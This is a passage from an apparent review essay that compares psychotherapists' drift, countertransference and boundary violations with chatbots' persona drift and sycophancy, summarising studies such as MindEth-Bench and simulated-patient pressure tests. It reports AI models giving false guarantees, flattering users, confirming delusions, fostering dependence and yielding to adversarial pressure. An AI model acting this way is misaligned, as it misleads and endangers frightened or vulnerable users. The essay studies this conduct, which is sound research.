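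Capping requires access to a model's activations, so a company that builds a support product on another firm's closed model could not add it. It is also unclear whether capping would have stopped the eighteenth reply, because nobody has tested it on false reassurance.

### Where drifting conversations settle

Drift seems to level off rather than grow without limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) found this in both artificial rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and also found that drift settled at a lower level when models were reminded of the goal.

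Chatbot conversations can drift from many different starting points to the same pattern of behaviour, which researchers call an attractor state. The pattern may depend on the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated each other, their replies moved toward a pattern typical of that model, whatever the topic. The paper also cites an earlier example from Anthropic, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 usually drifted from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and then to exchanging symbols.

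When different models debated, each usually moved toward its partner. On average, their final replies were 23.6% closer together than the regions they reached when debating copies of themselves. The two models often moved by different amounts. On a scale where 0 means a model stayed in its own region and 1 means it reached its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Some models also made their partners flatter more.

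No human took part in these debates, so they provide little direct evidence of how a model behaves with a frightened person. But they suggest that how easily a model is swayed by its partner is a property of the model, which a developer could measure before release.

A chatbot can also drift back toward its default assistant behavior. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned fictional characters such as HAL 9000 to seven models and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. The replies gradually came to resemble those of the same model with no character assigned. The models also refused more unsafe requests as the conversations went on. Losing the character would be a failure for a companion product, though its users might be safer. A treatment chatbot that drifted this way could stop delivering the treatment while remaining polite and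 careful.

A chatbot can suddenly return to its default character simply because its software stops sending its instructions. In February 2026, a personal assistant named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had sent Paul's instructions when a conversation began but left them out each time it resumed. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, had first suspected that repeated automated messages had gradually weakened the character.

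Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. Without the instructions, 37 of 40 conversations went wrong after one or more automated messages, while none of 20 did when the software sent the instructions every time. Fifteen automated messages caused no more failures than one, which is evidence against gradual erosion. A conversation rich in personal detail could keep the chatbot in character for at least one more turn without the instructions, and restoring the instructions brought Paul back immediately.

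The fault was also hard to see because some of the affected assistants resumed normal conversation after the user corrected them. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 assistants that still had their instructions. The case for borrowing therapy's checks depends on departures showing in the transcript, but here they often showed only when somebody asked who was speaking. This was one model in one software system, but a support product that lost its instructions this way would presumably also lose the safety limits written in them.

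### Three time scales

The experiments so far concern drift within a conversation. A chatbot can also change between conversations, either because it stores information about the user or because its developer changes the model.

Many chatbots keep short notes about a user and add them to the instructions at the start of each new conversation. Suppose the chatbot in the example stored the note "finds statistics unhelpful, prefers reassurance". If the woman calmly asked about a new symptom a week later, the note could shape the reply. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) notes that, unlike in ordinary sycophancy, a belief or preference can influence the answer without the user repeating it. A therapist's case notes could mislead in a similar way, but the therapist can remember the night the client expressed the preference and judge whether it still applies.

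*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored notes about a user, followed by a new question. The median failure rate was 97% in 200 cases designed to lead the model to agree with the user's stored beliefs, and 53% in another 200 designed to lead it to use irrelevant personal information. These figures show that the weakness is widespread, but they don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail. Another 100 cases contained useful notes, so that a model could not get a perfect score by ignoring its memory.

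A model update can change a chatbot's character for every user at once, even if no conversation has gone wrong. Lu and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues showing that further training can shift a model's character and that the model's activations can reveal the shift. Developers also make such changes on purpose, as OpenAI did when it retrained ChatGPT to handle emotional reliance differently. For someone who talks to a chatbot every evening, an update might be like being switched without warning to a new therapist who has the old one's notes.

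Each kind of change needs its own comparison. A researcher would detect drift within a conversation by comparing early and late replies. They would test the effect of memory by asking the same question with and without the stored notes, and the effect of an update by sending the same messages to the old and new models. A researcher who only compared transcripts from one month to the next could easily mistake an update for drift. Fraile Navarro avoided this problem by using the same version of Claude throughout.

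### Whether therapists and models drift in the same sense

The models in the Assistant Axis study had no treatment to deliver, so they could not drift in Waller and Turner's sense. They moved away from a general character, which is closer to a change in a therapist's manner than to leaving out a part of treatment such as exposure. The voice assistant ARC's omissions fit Waller and Turner's sense better, because ARC had a written plan and usually followed it.

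The causes seem to differ as well. In Waller and Turner's account, a therapist learns to put off frightening exercises because doing so brings relief, and she can carry that lesson to next week's session and to other clients. A language model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so it learns nothing lasting from a reply that calms the user. That reply can affect later ones only through the text of the conversation or stored notes. The developer's training may have rewarded soothing replies, but that tendency would be present from the first turn.

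A chatbot can also recover from drift faster than a therapist. A therapist who fears exposure therapy may need a workshop to change her beliefs, whereas a model can return to its character in the next reply if the software restores its instructions or the user asks about something practical, though it can drift again just as quickly.

Therapists and chatbots go wrong in the same situation, when someone is frightened and the easiest reply is a soothing one. This similarity justifies looking for the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of transcripts, but not assuming that a chatbot's mistakes build up slowly. If a user first says how frightened she is in the second turn, the chatbot may make a false promise right then, and a rater who checks only the last part of each conversation would miss it.

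## Countertransference and a chatbot's tendency to please

According to Waller and Turner, therapists give soothing replies because these bring relief to both therapist and client. Psychoanalysts had an older explanation, countertransference, in which the client's story stirs up the therapist's own unresolved feelings and the therapist responds partly to those. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is sycophancy, which can produce the same kind of reply but has a very different cause.

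### What countertransference means

In transference, a client directs feelings about an important person, such as a parent, at the therapist. Freud introduced the term countertransference around 1910 for the therapist's unconscious, defensive reactions to transference. In this classical sense, it was always an obstacle. From the late 1940s, according to *Clinicians’ Emotional Reactions toward Patients with Depressive Symptoms in Mood Disorders*, analysts such as Paula Heimann and Heinrich Racker began to see it as a possible source of insight into the client. The term then widened to cover all of a therapist's reactions, conscious or not.

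In *Countertransference and the Therapist's Inner Experience*, Gelso and Hayes offer an integrative definition of countertransference. They keep Freud's idea that it comes from the therapist's own conflicts and vulnerabilities, but they don't require it to be a response to transference or assume that it does harm.

How researchers define countertransference changes which reactions they count. In *Therapist Perspectives on Countertransference*, Hayes, McCracken and colleagues (1998) included only reactions that therapists traced to an unresolved inner conflict. They excluded feelings that one therapist attributed to premenstrual syndrome, though the broad definition would have included them.

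An inner reaction is also different from what the therapist does about it. A therapist may feel a strong urge to tell a frightened client that all will be well, notice the urge, and ask a question instead, in which case a recording of the session would contain only the question.

### Too close and too distant

Hayes, McCracken and colleagues studied eight experienced therapists, each of whom treated one woman for 12 to 20 sessions. An interviewer watched every session and questioned the therapist straight afterwards. The therapists described countertransference in 101 of the 127 sessions, so even clinicians whose peers considered them experts had these reactions in most sessions.

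One therapist was about to get married while treating a client whose marriage was in trouble. He kept encouraging her to stay with her husband, and told the interviewer, "Marriage is wonderful. It will all work out fine in the end." This is over-involvement, because his hopes for his own marriage influenced his advice about hers. Another found it hard to end his work with clients. In the final session he pulled back from his client and avoided exploring her feelings, which is withdrawal.

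Dadlani (2010), in *Countertransference Behavior and Alliance Quality as a Function of Therapist Self-Insight*, describes a questionnaire by Friedman and Gelso that covers two kinds of countertransference behaviour. The disapproving or avoidant kind includes criticising the client and often changing the subject. The kind that looks supportive includes befriending the client and giving too much reassurance or advice. Friedman and Gelso concluded that the second kind is also avoidant, because a therapist who rushes to comfort a client gets away from the client's distress.

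Therapists may find supportive countertransference harder to spot in themselves. Dadlani cites a study of 50 trainees by Ligiéro and Gelso in which supervisors, but not the trainees, judged the bond with the client to be weaker when the trainee showed more supportive countertransference. In *Rethinking treatment failures*, Italian therapists filled in a questionnaire about their feelings in treatments that had failed. None came out as mainly over-involved, although 32% came out as mainly parental or protective. A therapist might well use "protective" for feelings that a supervisor would call over-involved.

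### What the meta-analyses found

Researchers call a therapist's handling of these reactions countertransference management, and they usually divide it into five abilities:

- self-insight, which means knowing what one feels and why
- self-integration, a stable sense of self that includes knowing where one's own feelings end and the client's begin
- anxiety management, or keeping one's own anxiety from getting in the way
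- empathy, both feeling with the client and understanding the client's experience
- conceptualising skill, the ability to make sense of the client and of the relationship.

Hayes, Gelso and colleagues (2018), in *Countertransference management and effective psychotherapy*, combined the available studies in three meta-analyses.

| Relationship | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Participants |
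|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countertransference reactions and client outcome | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 | 14 | 973 |
| Management and countertransference reactions | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.10 | 13 | 1,065 |
| Management and client outcome | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.60 | 9 | 392 |

Clients did slightly worse when therapists had more countertransference reactions, which accounted for under 3% of the differences in outcome. How well therapists managed these reactions accounted for about 15%, but the confidence interval runs from 3% to 36%, and the nine studies behind that estimate averaged only 44 participants each.

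All three analyses showed significant heterogeneity, meaning that the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain, so an average may not describe any particular clinic or kind of client. The studies also differed in method. Some of those Dadlani reviews had trainees respond to a recording of an actress playing a client, while others had supervisors rate real treatments.

The findings are also correlational. Dadlani describes one study of 12 successful and 8 unsuccessful treatments in which supervisors rated the therapists' avoidance and helped rate how much clients benefited. A supervisor who thought a case had gone badly could have remembered more avoidance in it. A difficult client might also provoke strong reactions and improve less, whatever the therapist did.

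If management helped clients only by reducing harmful reactions, its correlation with outcome should be about −0.27 × −0.16, or 0.04. The actual correlation is roughly nine times as large. Management may also help in other ways, such as by turning a reaction into something useful, or the questionnaires may partly measure whether someone is a good therapist. Dadlani supports the second possibility, noting that the original management questionnaire covered general traits, such as whether the therapist tends to be troubled by anxiety, more than conduct in sessions.

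In her own study of eight trainees, those with more self-insight showed somewhat more countertransference behaviour, yet their clients reported a better working relationship. The sample is too small to establish anything, but the result suggests that not every such behaviour is a failure.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

A chatbot has no wedding coming up, so an explanation of its over-reassurance has to start with its training. Developers commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

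1. People compare pairs of replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of reply that people chose.
3. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user, agreement earns a higher score. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that replies matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen in preference data from Anthropic. The paper also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

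Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the third step makes matters worse. In the idealised version of this training, the chance of each reply changes as follows:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the woman waiting for her biopsy result writes that her lump can't be cancer because it doesn't hurt, which is faulty reasoning. Before this training, the chatbot agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. If agreement has a reward of 1, correction has a reward of 0, and β is 1, agreement gets a weight of 0.3 × 2.72, or about 0.82, and correction keeps a weight of 0.7. After training, the chatbot agrees 54% of the time, or 76% if β is 2.

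A chatbot that initially agrees only 1% of the time would agree just 2.7% of the time with β at 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly vanishes when a model is already confident of the right answer. The effect can also appear where correction earns a higher reward on average, because strong training favours the highest-scoring replies, and a few agreeable replies may score highest. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this predicted which way the chatbot's behaviour shifted.

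They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief. The eighteenth reply in the invented conversation doesn't fit that definition, because "Just tell me" isn't a belief and the lump may turn out to be harmless. The same arithmetic would apply if people preferred promises to honest uncertainty, but whether they do would need its own test.

Warmth may bring a similar problem. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title gives the finding that training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. About 10% of the user discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour, and some users defended it as a legitimate therapeutic technique.

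### Telling support from endorsement

That defence has some merit. "This sounds frightening" and "you're going to be fine" are both supportive, but only the second makes a claim about the biopsy. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that models trained on preference data that reward affirmation fail to distinguish these two kinds of support.

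Some tests of sycophancy also confuse it with ordinary therapeutic technique. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations in which chatbots had fed people's delusions. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user, for example by saying that an idea could become worth billions. The researchers also counted reflective summaries as sycophantic, and these made up 36.3% of messages. Therapists routinely restate what a client has said, so the second figure is weak evidence of sycophancy unless the restatement also inflated the idea, as it often did in these logs.

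Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a test that scores a chatbot's sycophancy separately from how well it acknowledges the user's feelings and choices. A language model plays a user who pushes for a particular answer over five turns, and a judge model then gives the whole conversation both scores. A chatbot fails on sycophancy if it abandons a well-supported view because the user insists or is upset. It fails on acknowledgement if it ignores what the user shared, exaggerates it, or takes over a decision that belongs to the user.

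Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models on 500 scenarios. Under sustained pressure the models gave in, and when told to put accuracy first they became cold and dismissive. A test that measured only sycophancy would have counted the second result as an improvement. The two failures resemble a therapist's over-involvement and withdrawal, but the models' coldness came from an instruction to be accurate, while the therapist's came from a dread of endings. The researchers also made the scenarios deliberately hard. They wrote two versions of each, and if another model failed only one of them, they kept that one.

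The harm sycophancy does seems to depend on both the model and the conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) measured how often replies that validated a simulated user's emotions also confirmed a delusion or enabled harm. For open-source models, the rate was 73 to 81% when the user was delusional and 28 to 38% when the user was distressed but not delusional. The two proprietary models stayed below 5% in both cases, so a chatbot can comfort people without endorsing their beliefs. The paper also found that long runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer safety interventions in both kinds of conversation. A failure to challenge the user's premises distinguished the delusional conversations.

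### The audit of 810 conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) is the most detailed study of how supportive replies can reinforce a user's difficulties. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues call this problem a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. For example, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask a chatbot whether he could have left the gas on. The reply "I'm sure you turned it off" calms him, but the doubt returns and he asks again, because he has learned to deal with doubt by asking.

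The audit combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, agreement with a belief, or help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. It was told to stay in character while trying to draw out a harmful reply. Each conversation ended when Claude judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. Judge models rated the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clear harm).

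Concern was highest for users with psychosis or mania. It was lowest for users with obsessive-compulsive disorder and for those who mainly wanted reassurance or quick relief. This could mean chatbots handle requests for reassurance fairly well, or that the judge models rated comforting replies as mild. The woman with the biopsy most resembles the users seeking reassurance, so the audit gives less reason to worry about her than its headline suggests.

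Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02 (lower is better), followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Because Claude had also played the user and judged the replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated Claude's audit with GPT-5 in those roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They say this rules out favouritism, but they re-audited only Claude, so its new score comes from a different judge than the other chatbots' scores. All nine models date from before 2026.

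Concern rose as conversations went on, which fits the idea of a loop. However, the simulated user kept pushing and stopped once it got a harmful reply, so the design itself would produce some rise. Two further experiments are more informative. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a reply had reached a score of 7 and changed one message.

In the first experiment, they rewrote the user message that came just before the bad reply to make it calmer, then had the chatbot write new replies to both versions. The replies to the calmer message were far less concerning. In the second, they replaced the bad reply with a safer one and continued the conversation. The next reply improved, and a difference of about 0.4 points persisted over five more turns. Both messages therefore mattered, though the statistical evidence was much stronger for the user's. Lu and colleagues likewise found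 that the latest message mattered most. The second experiment suggests that catching one bad reply early helps a little for some time, at least with a simulated user.

Clinicians agreed only loosely about what was concerning. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41, while a clinician's ratings and the judge model's correlated at 0.49. The judge model matched a clinician's ratings about as well as another clinician did.

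The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, cautions that the results do not show how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. The audit also accessed the models through programming interfaces, without the consumer apps' instructions, filters and memory. That difference may matter, since *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) indicates that the way people reach a model can change how much it flatters them.

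### Whether the causes are alike

The therapist who was about to marry and the chatbot in the example gave nearly the same reassurance. The therapist's reassurance depended on his circumstances. Another therapist, or the same one a few years later, might instead have asked what the client wanted from her marriage. The chatbot's reassurance would come from the text of the conversation and from tendencies that every copy of the model acquired in training.

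If these explanations are right, a therapist's over-involvement should occur mostly around topics that are sensitive for the therapist. Hayes, McCracken and colleagues found some evidence of this. Therapists' unresolved issues with their own families often came up when clients talked about theirs. A chatbot's sycophancy should depend on what people rewarded in training and what the user asks for.

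The audit supports the part about users, but one version of countertransference would support it too. *Navigating the Countertransference Experience* (Barreto and Matos, 2024) separates reactions that come from the therapist's own conflicts from those that a client would draw out of almost anyone. In one example, a client who has been abandoned before keeps questioning whether therapy is worth it. The therapist feels powerless and gradually disengages, which confirms the client's fear. A chatbot that keeps supplying what a vulnerable user asks for resembles this second kind of reaction much more closely than it resembles the bridegroom.

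Even so, the therapist disengages because feeling powerless is unpleasant, while the chatbot's tendency to please can be explained without any such feeling. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models put into words what they assumed about users. In conversations that test for social sycophancy, the most common two-word phrase in those assumptions was "seeking validation". A model that assumes this may flatter people simply because it interprets their messages as requests for flattery. Correcting the assumption might then fix the problem, but a similar correction would do little for a therapist who knows what the client needs and can't bear to provide it.

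### Feelings as information

A therapist can also learn from an unwelcome reaction. Barreto and Matos imagine one who notices that a session feels like a boxing match and that he wants to beat the client. He can then ask himself whether the client makes other people feel the same way, and perhaps raise it with the client. But the rivalry could be entirely his own, and Barreto and Matos warn that therapists who rely too heavily on such feelings can end up blaming clients for them.

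Nobody has established a similar use for anything inside a language model. A chatbot might write "I notice I want to reassure you" because therapists write such things, whether or not the sentence describes what the model is doing. Lu and colleagues measured a model's activations, but nobody has shown that a clinician could learn anything about the user from activations that isn't in the transcript. Countertransference management, as measured, includes self-insight and anxiety management, so its correlation of 0.39 with outcome can't be used to estimate how much a chatbot's users would gain from better control of sycophancy.

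Monitoring doesn't require knowing whether a model feels anything. A supervisor listening to a recording can mark excessive reassurance without knowing what the therapist felt, and a judge model can do the same with a chatbot's transcript. Correcting the problem is different, because a therapist can say what made her reassure the client, and talking about it may change what she does next time. A developer who asks a chatbot why it made a reassuring promise gets only another generated reply, and would learn more by changing the instructions, the training data or the user's message and checking whether the promise disappears.

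## Boundary crossings and boundary violations

Marking a reply as too reassuring assumes that the reply has passed a limit. Therapists call such limits boundaries. In *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), Gutheil and Gabbard used "boundary crossing" as a neutral term for any departure from a therapist's usual limits, and "boundary violation" for a crossing that harms the client. In *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (1998), they kept "crossing" for departures that do no harm and may help, which is now the usual meaning. For example, helping a client up after a fall is a crossing, while asking a client to pick up the therapist's dry cleaning is a violation.

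Their basic test is to ask, "Is this what a therapist does?" They apply it under nine headings, six of which appear below. The chatbot column is inference, because they wrote only about people.

| Heading | A therapist's departure | A possible chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Writing a stern letter to a client's employer | Agreeing to be the user's doctor |
| Time | Seeing a hospital patient from 2 to 6 in the morning | Carrying on after a treatment session's planned end |
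| Place | Holding sessions over lunch | Sending unprompted messages to the user's phone |
| Gifts and services | Giving a crying client a leather tissue case | Unlocking a paid feature after a painful disclosure |
| Self-disclosure | Describing one's own dreams or finances | Describing a childhood |
| Physical contact | Hugging a client at every session | Writing out a hug in a role-play |

Some of these equivalents are strained. A general chatbot has no office or closing hour, so time and place matter much less. Self-disclosure becomes a different problem because a chatbot that talks about its childhood, unlike a therapist who says too much about hers, is describing one it never had.

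The same kind of act, such as giving a gift, can be a boundary crossing or a boundary violation. The therapist who gave away the tissue case realised in supervision that the gift was a bribe to head off the client's anger. Another therapist sent flowers to the hospital when a client gave birth after years of apparent infertility, and Gutheil and Gabbard considered this fitting. They add that a departure from usual practice does less harm if therapist and client can talk about it afterwards.

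According to Psychiatric Times' *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice*, a violation serves the therapist's wishes at the client's expense. Nobody has shown that a chatbot has wishes, although its maker may profit when a lonely user keeps talking. The other part of the definition, harm to the client, applies to chatbots more easily, but a rater can seldom see harm in a transcript. "You're going to be fine. I promise" would be a violation if it led the woman waiting for her biopsy result to put off her follow-up appointment, but it might do no harm if she slept well and went anyway.

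### The slippery slope

Interest in small departures from the therapist's role grew out of concern about the most serious one, sex between therapist and client. Gutheil and Gabbard wrote that it rarely happens suddenly. In a common sequence, the two start using first names, then chat about personal matters, then hug, then meet for lunch and later for dinner.

One boundary crossing could lead to another in at least two ways. The client may come to expect more. In one case, a therapist pouring coffee felt obliged to offer the client some, and the client brought doughnuts to the next session. The therapist may also feel unable to restore the boundary. *Boundary Management for Cognitive Behavioral Therapies* (Gottlieb, Younggren and Murch, 2009) describes a therapist who talks about himself to a client and later learns that she has a personality disorder. He may then keep talking about himself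 so as not to seem cold or inconsistent.

A chatbot's user could come to expect more. The chatbot would not fear seeming inconsistent, but it might still copy its own earlier replies.

The slippery slope argument, that small boundary crossings lead to exploitation, has a statistical weakness. Psychiatrists started with therapists who had exploited clients and found small crossings in their past. Kroll (2001), in *Boundary Violations*, objected that this method does not show how many therapists make the same crossings and never exploit anyone.

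Suppose that 500 of 1,000 therapists sometimes let sessions run over, and that 10 of the 1,000 eventually exploit a client, nine of whom had let sessions run over. This small crossing preceded 90% of the serious cases, but only 1.8% of the therapists who made it went on to exploit anyone. The rate among the other 500 is 0.2%, so the crossing is a real warning sign, but a supervisor who assumed that every therapist who made it would exploit a client would be wrong about 98% of them.

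In *Boundaries, Culture, and Psychotherapy*, Gabbard (2001) replied that he had never considered the slide from crossings to violations inevitable, any more than marijuana use inevitably leads to heroin use. He and Gutheil had based the slippery slope idea on hundreds of serious cases and meant it to help therapists notice early signs and stop. This is a reasonable defence of the idea as a warning, but it does not establish how often crossings lead to violations.

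Surveys of ordinary practice supply only part of the evidence needed to find out how often small boundary crossings lead to harm. For *Dual Relationships between Therapist & Client*, Borys and Pope sent questionnaires to 4,800 psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers about social, financial and other involvements with clients outside therapy. Just under half replied, and most of those asked about their own conduct said they had rarely or never had such involvements. Researchers would also need to follow the clients of therapists who had made small crossings.

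Gottlieb and colleagues examined boundaries in cognitive behavioural therapy, which often takes the therapist out of the office or involves some self-disclosure. They knew of no data showing that clients tend to misread this flexibility as unprofessional, or that other therapies are safer. But they warned that a distressed therapist's self-disclosure can be a first step toward boundary violations, and concluded that rigid rules cannot determine where boundaries lie.

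### Rules applied without context

By 1998, Gutheil and Gabbard worried that people were applying their ideas too strictly. In one case from *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, a patient sobbed in her doctor's office about several recent deaths in her family. He phoned that evening to ask if she was all right. She said she was, and later reported the call to the state licensing board as a boundary violation.

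In another case, a board judged a community case manager by the standards of psychoanalysis. Her job was to give practical help, and she had taken a client and the client's family to the beach along with her own family. The lawsuit that followed produced no evidence of exploitation or harm. Gutheil and Gabbard asked boards to consider the context of each case and to stop relying on lists of forbidden acts.

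Excessive caution can hurt clients too. Kroll retells a case in which a trainee analyst stayed so neutral that he never asked about a client's seriously ill baby. At the next session she told him that he was sicker than she was, and she left treatment. Kroll also cites a study by Dalenberg, where trauma patients found a therapist's unexplained refusals more distressing than limited self-disclosure or a clear explanation. This evidence is modest because the patients were reporting on their own therapy. Still, a developer could easily make the trainee's mistake by training a chatbot to avoid any sentence that sounds like a commitment.

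In Psychiatric News' *Clinicians Need to Be Sensitive to Patient-Doctor Boundaries, Says Gabbard* (2016), Gabbard calls his earlier hope that clearer teaching would work better than stricter rules naive, because therapists who had learned about early warning signs went on to commit serious violations. Some were respected clinicians with no history of ethics problems who persuaded themselves that their case was an exception. He now considers regular consultation with a colleague the most effective prevention. But Psychiatric Times' *Prevention of Boundary Violations* describes a therapist who was having sex with a client and told his consultant only about "struggles with countertransference".

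A chatbot's developer can rely less on such accounts if it keeps the conversations. But a chatbot, too, may break a rule it can state. A model that can explain why nobody should promise a good biopsy result may still promise one when a frightened user begs for it. Developers can find out by testing the model under that kind of pressure.

### Fifty simulated patients

Two studies from 2026 used simulated users. Because no real person could be harmed, neither study could separate crossings from violations as therapists do. They counted replies that broke a written criterion, which are better called breaches.

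Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write profiles of 50 patients, each with a background, a psychological vulnerability and a description of what would count as a breach. GPT-5.2 then played the patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3, which are now fairly old models. GPT-5.2 also judged each reply, and the conversation ended at the first breach.

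The criteria covered six kinds of reply:

- guaranteeing that the user would be fine or that there was no risk
- taking on a professional's role, such as doctor or case manager
- presenting the chatbot as the user's only or main support
- confirming a harmful belief
- approving of self-harm
- giving direct medical advice.

The researchers applied pressure in two ways. Under fixed escalation, the patient followed a planned path from everyday worries to stronger demands, whatever the chatbot replied. Under adaptive pressure, GPT-5.2 looked for signs of weakening in each reply and aimed the next message at them.

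| | Fixed escalation | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 9.21 | 4.64 |
| Guarantees as a share of breaches | 56.5% | 48.5% |

The overall breach rates under fixed escalation and adaptive pressure differ by the equivalent of one conversation in 150. Individual models' rates ranged from 78% for Grok-3 to 98% for DeepSeek-Chat under fixed escalation, but were 88% for all three models under adaptive pressure.

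Guarantees were the most common breach, followed by taking on a professional role (20.5%) and encouraging dependence (12.1%). When the simulated patients had panic disorder, all of the breaches were guarantees, which a therapist using exposure would avoid. Direct medical advice was fairly rare, so a filter for chatbots acting as doctors would miss most of the breaches.

The average turn of the first breach, or time-to-breach, leaves out the conversations that reached turn 20 without a breach. If each of those had its first breach at turn 21, the earliest possible point, the averages would rise to about 10.7 and 6.6, though some might never have had one.

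The figure of 9.21 also partly reflects the script. In one profile, the first six turns were meant to build rapport through talk about café work and roommate trouble. A chatbot is unlikely to promise someone that they will be fine before they have said what frightens them. Adaptive pressure produced almost the same breach rate in half the turns, which suggests that the kind of pressure mattered more than the number of turns. *The Slow Drift of Support* is therefore weak evidence of slow drift.

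GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria, played the patients and judged the replies. The researchers reviewed conversations from 20 of the profiles by hand, but any oddity in how GPT-5.2 classifies promises could still affect every stage. They also found more breaches in Chinese than in English and caution that their results do not estimate risk in the real population.

### MindEth-Bench

*When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger test, MindEth-Bench, with 1,058 scenarios in Chinese covering 106 obligations from Chinese law, professional codes and clinical guidelines. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, and told them to act as a professional psychological counsellor. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, counted it as a breach when a model accepted the role of therapist.

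Another model played the user and could apply ten kinds of pressure, such as urgency, distrust, or a small request that gradually grew. Before each new message, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search tried out up to 20 possible exchanges with the tested model and favoured the kind of pressure that seemed most likely to work. Conversations ran for up to 15 turns and ended at the first breach.

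GPT-5.5 had the lowest breach rate. It failed in its first reply in 7.47% of scenarios, and by the end it had failed in 31.00%. To find how often a sound start led to a later failure, Wang and colleagues removed the immediate failures from both parts of the fraction:

(31.00 − 7.47) ÷ (100 − 7.47) = 23.53 ÷ 92.53 = 25.43%

GPT-5.5 failed on its first reply in 79 of 1,058 conversations and later in 249 of the remaining 979, so a test of first replies alone would have missed about three-quarters of its failures. At the other extreme, ChatCounselor, a model specialised for mental health, failed on its first reply in 66.73% of scenarios and by the end in 94.14%.

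Longer conversations can produce more failures by giving the model more chances to fail, even if the risk per turn does not rise. A constant risk of about 2.1% per turn over the 14 later turns would produce the later failure rate of 25.43%, and 2.1% is well below the 7.47% for the first reply. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios most likely to fail had already done so at the first reply and dropped out.

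Of the 5,286 breaches the seven open-weight models produced, 3,064 (58%) came within the first two turns. Among the longer conversations, the most common path went straight from full or partial refusal to doing what the user wanted. Gradual yielding was also common, but a monitor that checked only for that would miss many failures.

With Qwen3-32B, pressure chosen at random led to later failures in 13.2% of conversations that began well, compared with 44.3% for pressure chosen by the search. An ordinary frightened user doesn't rehearse 20 exchanges before sending a message, so GPT-5.5's 25.43% failure rate is probably well above what such a user would encounter.

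The overall rate also covers much more than emotional support. Only 129 scenarios concerned professional boundaries and multiple relationships, and the open-weight models failed in 58.58% of these, one of the lower rates. They failed most often on informed consent, service arrangements and crisis management (86.86% of scenarios). In one breach, a model agreed to use a psychological test not validated in China because a report was due in three days, which is bad practice but has little to do with comforting someone too much.

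### How far to trust the judge model

Qwen3-32B judged the replies in MindEth-Bench. To check its judgments, two experts independently rated 100 conversations. They agreed on 92% of them, with a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.83. After the experts resolved their disagreements, Wang and colleagues compared the model's judgments with the agreed ratings.

The judge model classified 87.0% of the conversations correctly. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90.6%, and its recall, the share of real breaches it caught, was 89.2%. These figures imply that the experts found 65 breaches and that the judge model caught 58 of them and raised six false alarms.

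The judge model raised false alarms on six of 35 sound conversations, a rate of 17%, which matters most for a model that usually behaves well. If the judge model made errors at the same rates on GPT-5.5's conversations, GPT-5.5's true breach rate would be nearer 19% than 31%. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on only 35 sound conversations, and the judge model may make different errors with different models. GPT-5.5's ranking above the other models is probably more reliable than its exact score.

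### What stopping at the first breach leaves out

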